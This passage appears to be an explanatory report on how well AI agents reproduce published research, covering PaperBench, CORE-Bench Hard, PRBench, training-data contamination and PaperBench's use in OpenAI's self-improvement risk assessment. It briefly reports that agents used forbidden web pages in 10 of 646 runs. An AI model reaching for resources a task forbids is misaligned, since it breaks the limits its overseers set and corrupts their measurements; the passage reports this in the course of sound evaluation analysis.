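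The newer models may also have had help that the rules were meant to exclude. The authors' code for almost all the papers is online, and a model trained since 2024 could have learned some of it. The testers caught agents using forbidden web pages in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero, but they can't detect what a model remembers in the same way.

Agents do very well when they have the authors' code. In Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard*, agents have to reproduce a paper's results from its published code, and the organisers declared the benchmark solved after Claude Opus 4.5's results. Working from the paper alone was still hard in other sciences in early 2026. *PRBench* (2026) gave agents 30 tasks from published physics papers. The best system scored 34%, and no agent reproduced a result from start to finish. The agents understood the methods fairly well but rarely got the right numbers.

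OpenAI uses PaperBench to help judge whether its models could speed up AI development, and its safety report for GPT-5.2-Codex includes a ten-paper version under the heading "AI Self-Improvement". But PaperBench's tasks are much smaller than rebuilding a leading AI system. Each agent had one GPU, while the teams that rebuilt GPT-3 used hundreds and spent much of their time dealing with broken machines and faults that appeared only at full scale. A high score on PaperBench is weak evidence that an agent could manage a training run of that size.
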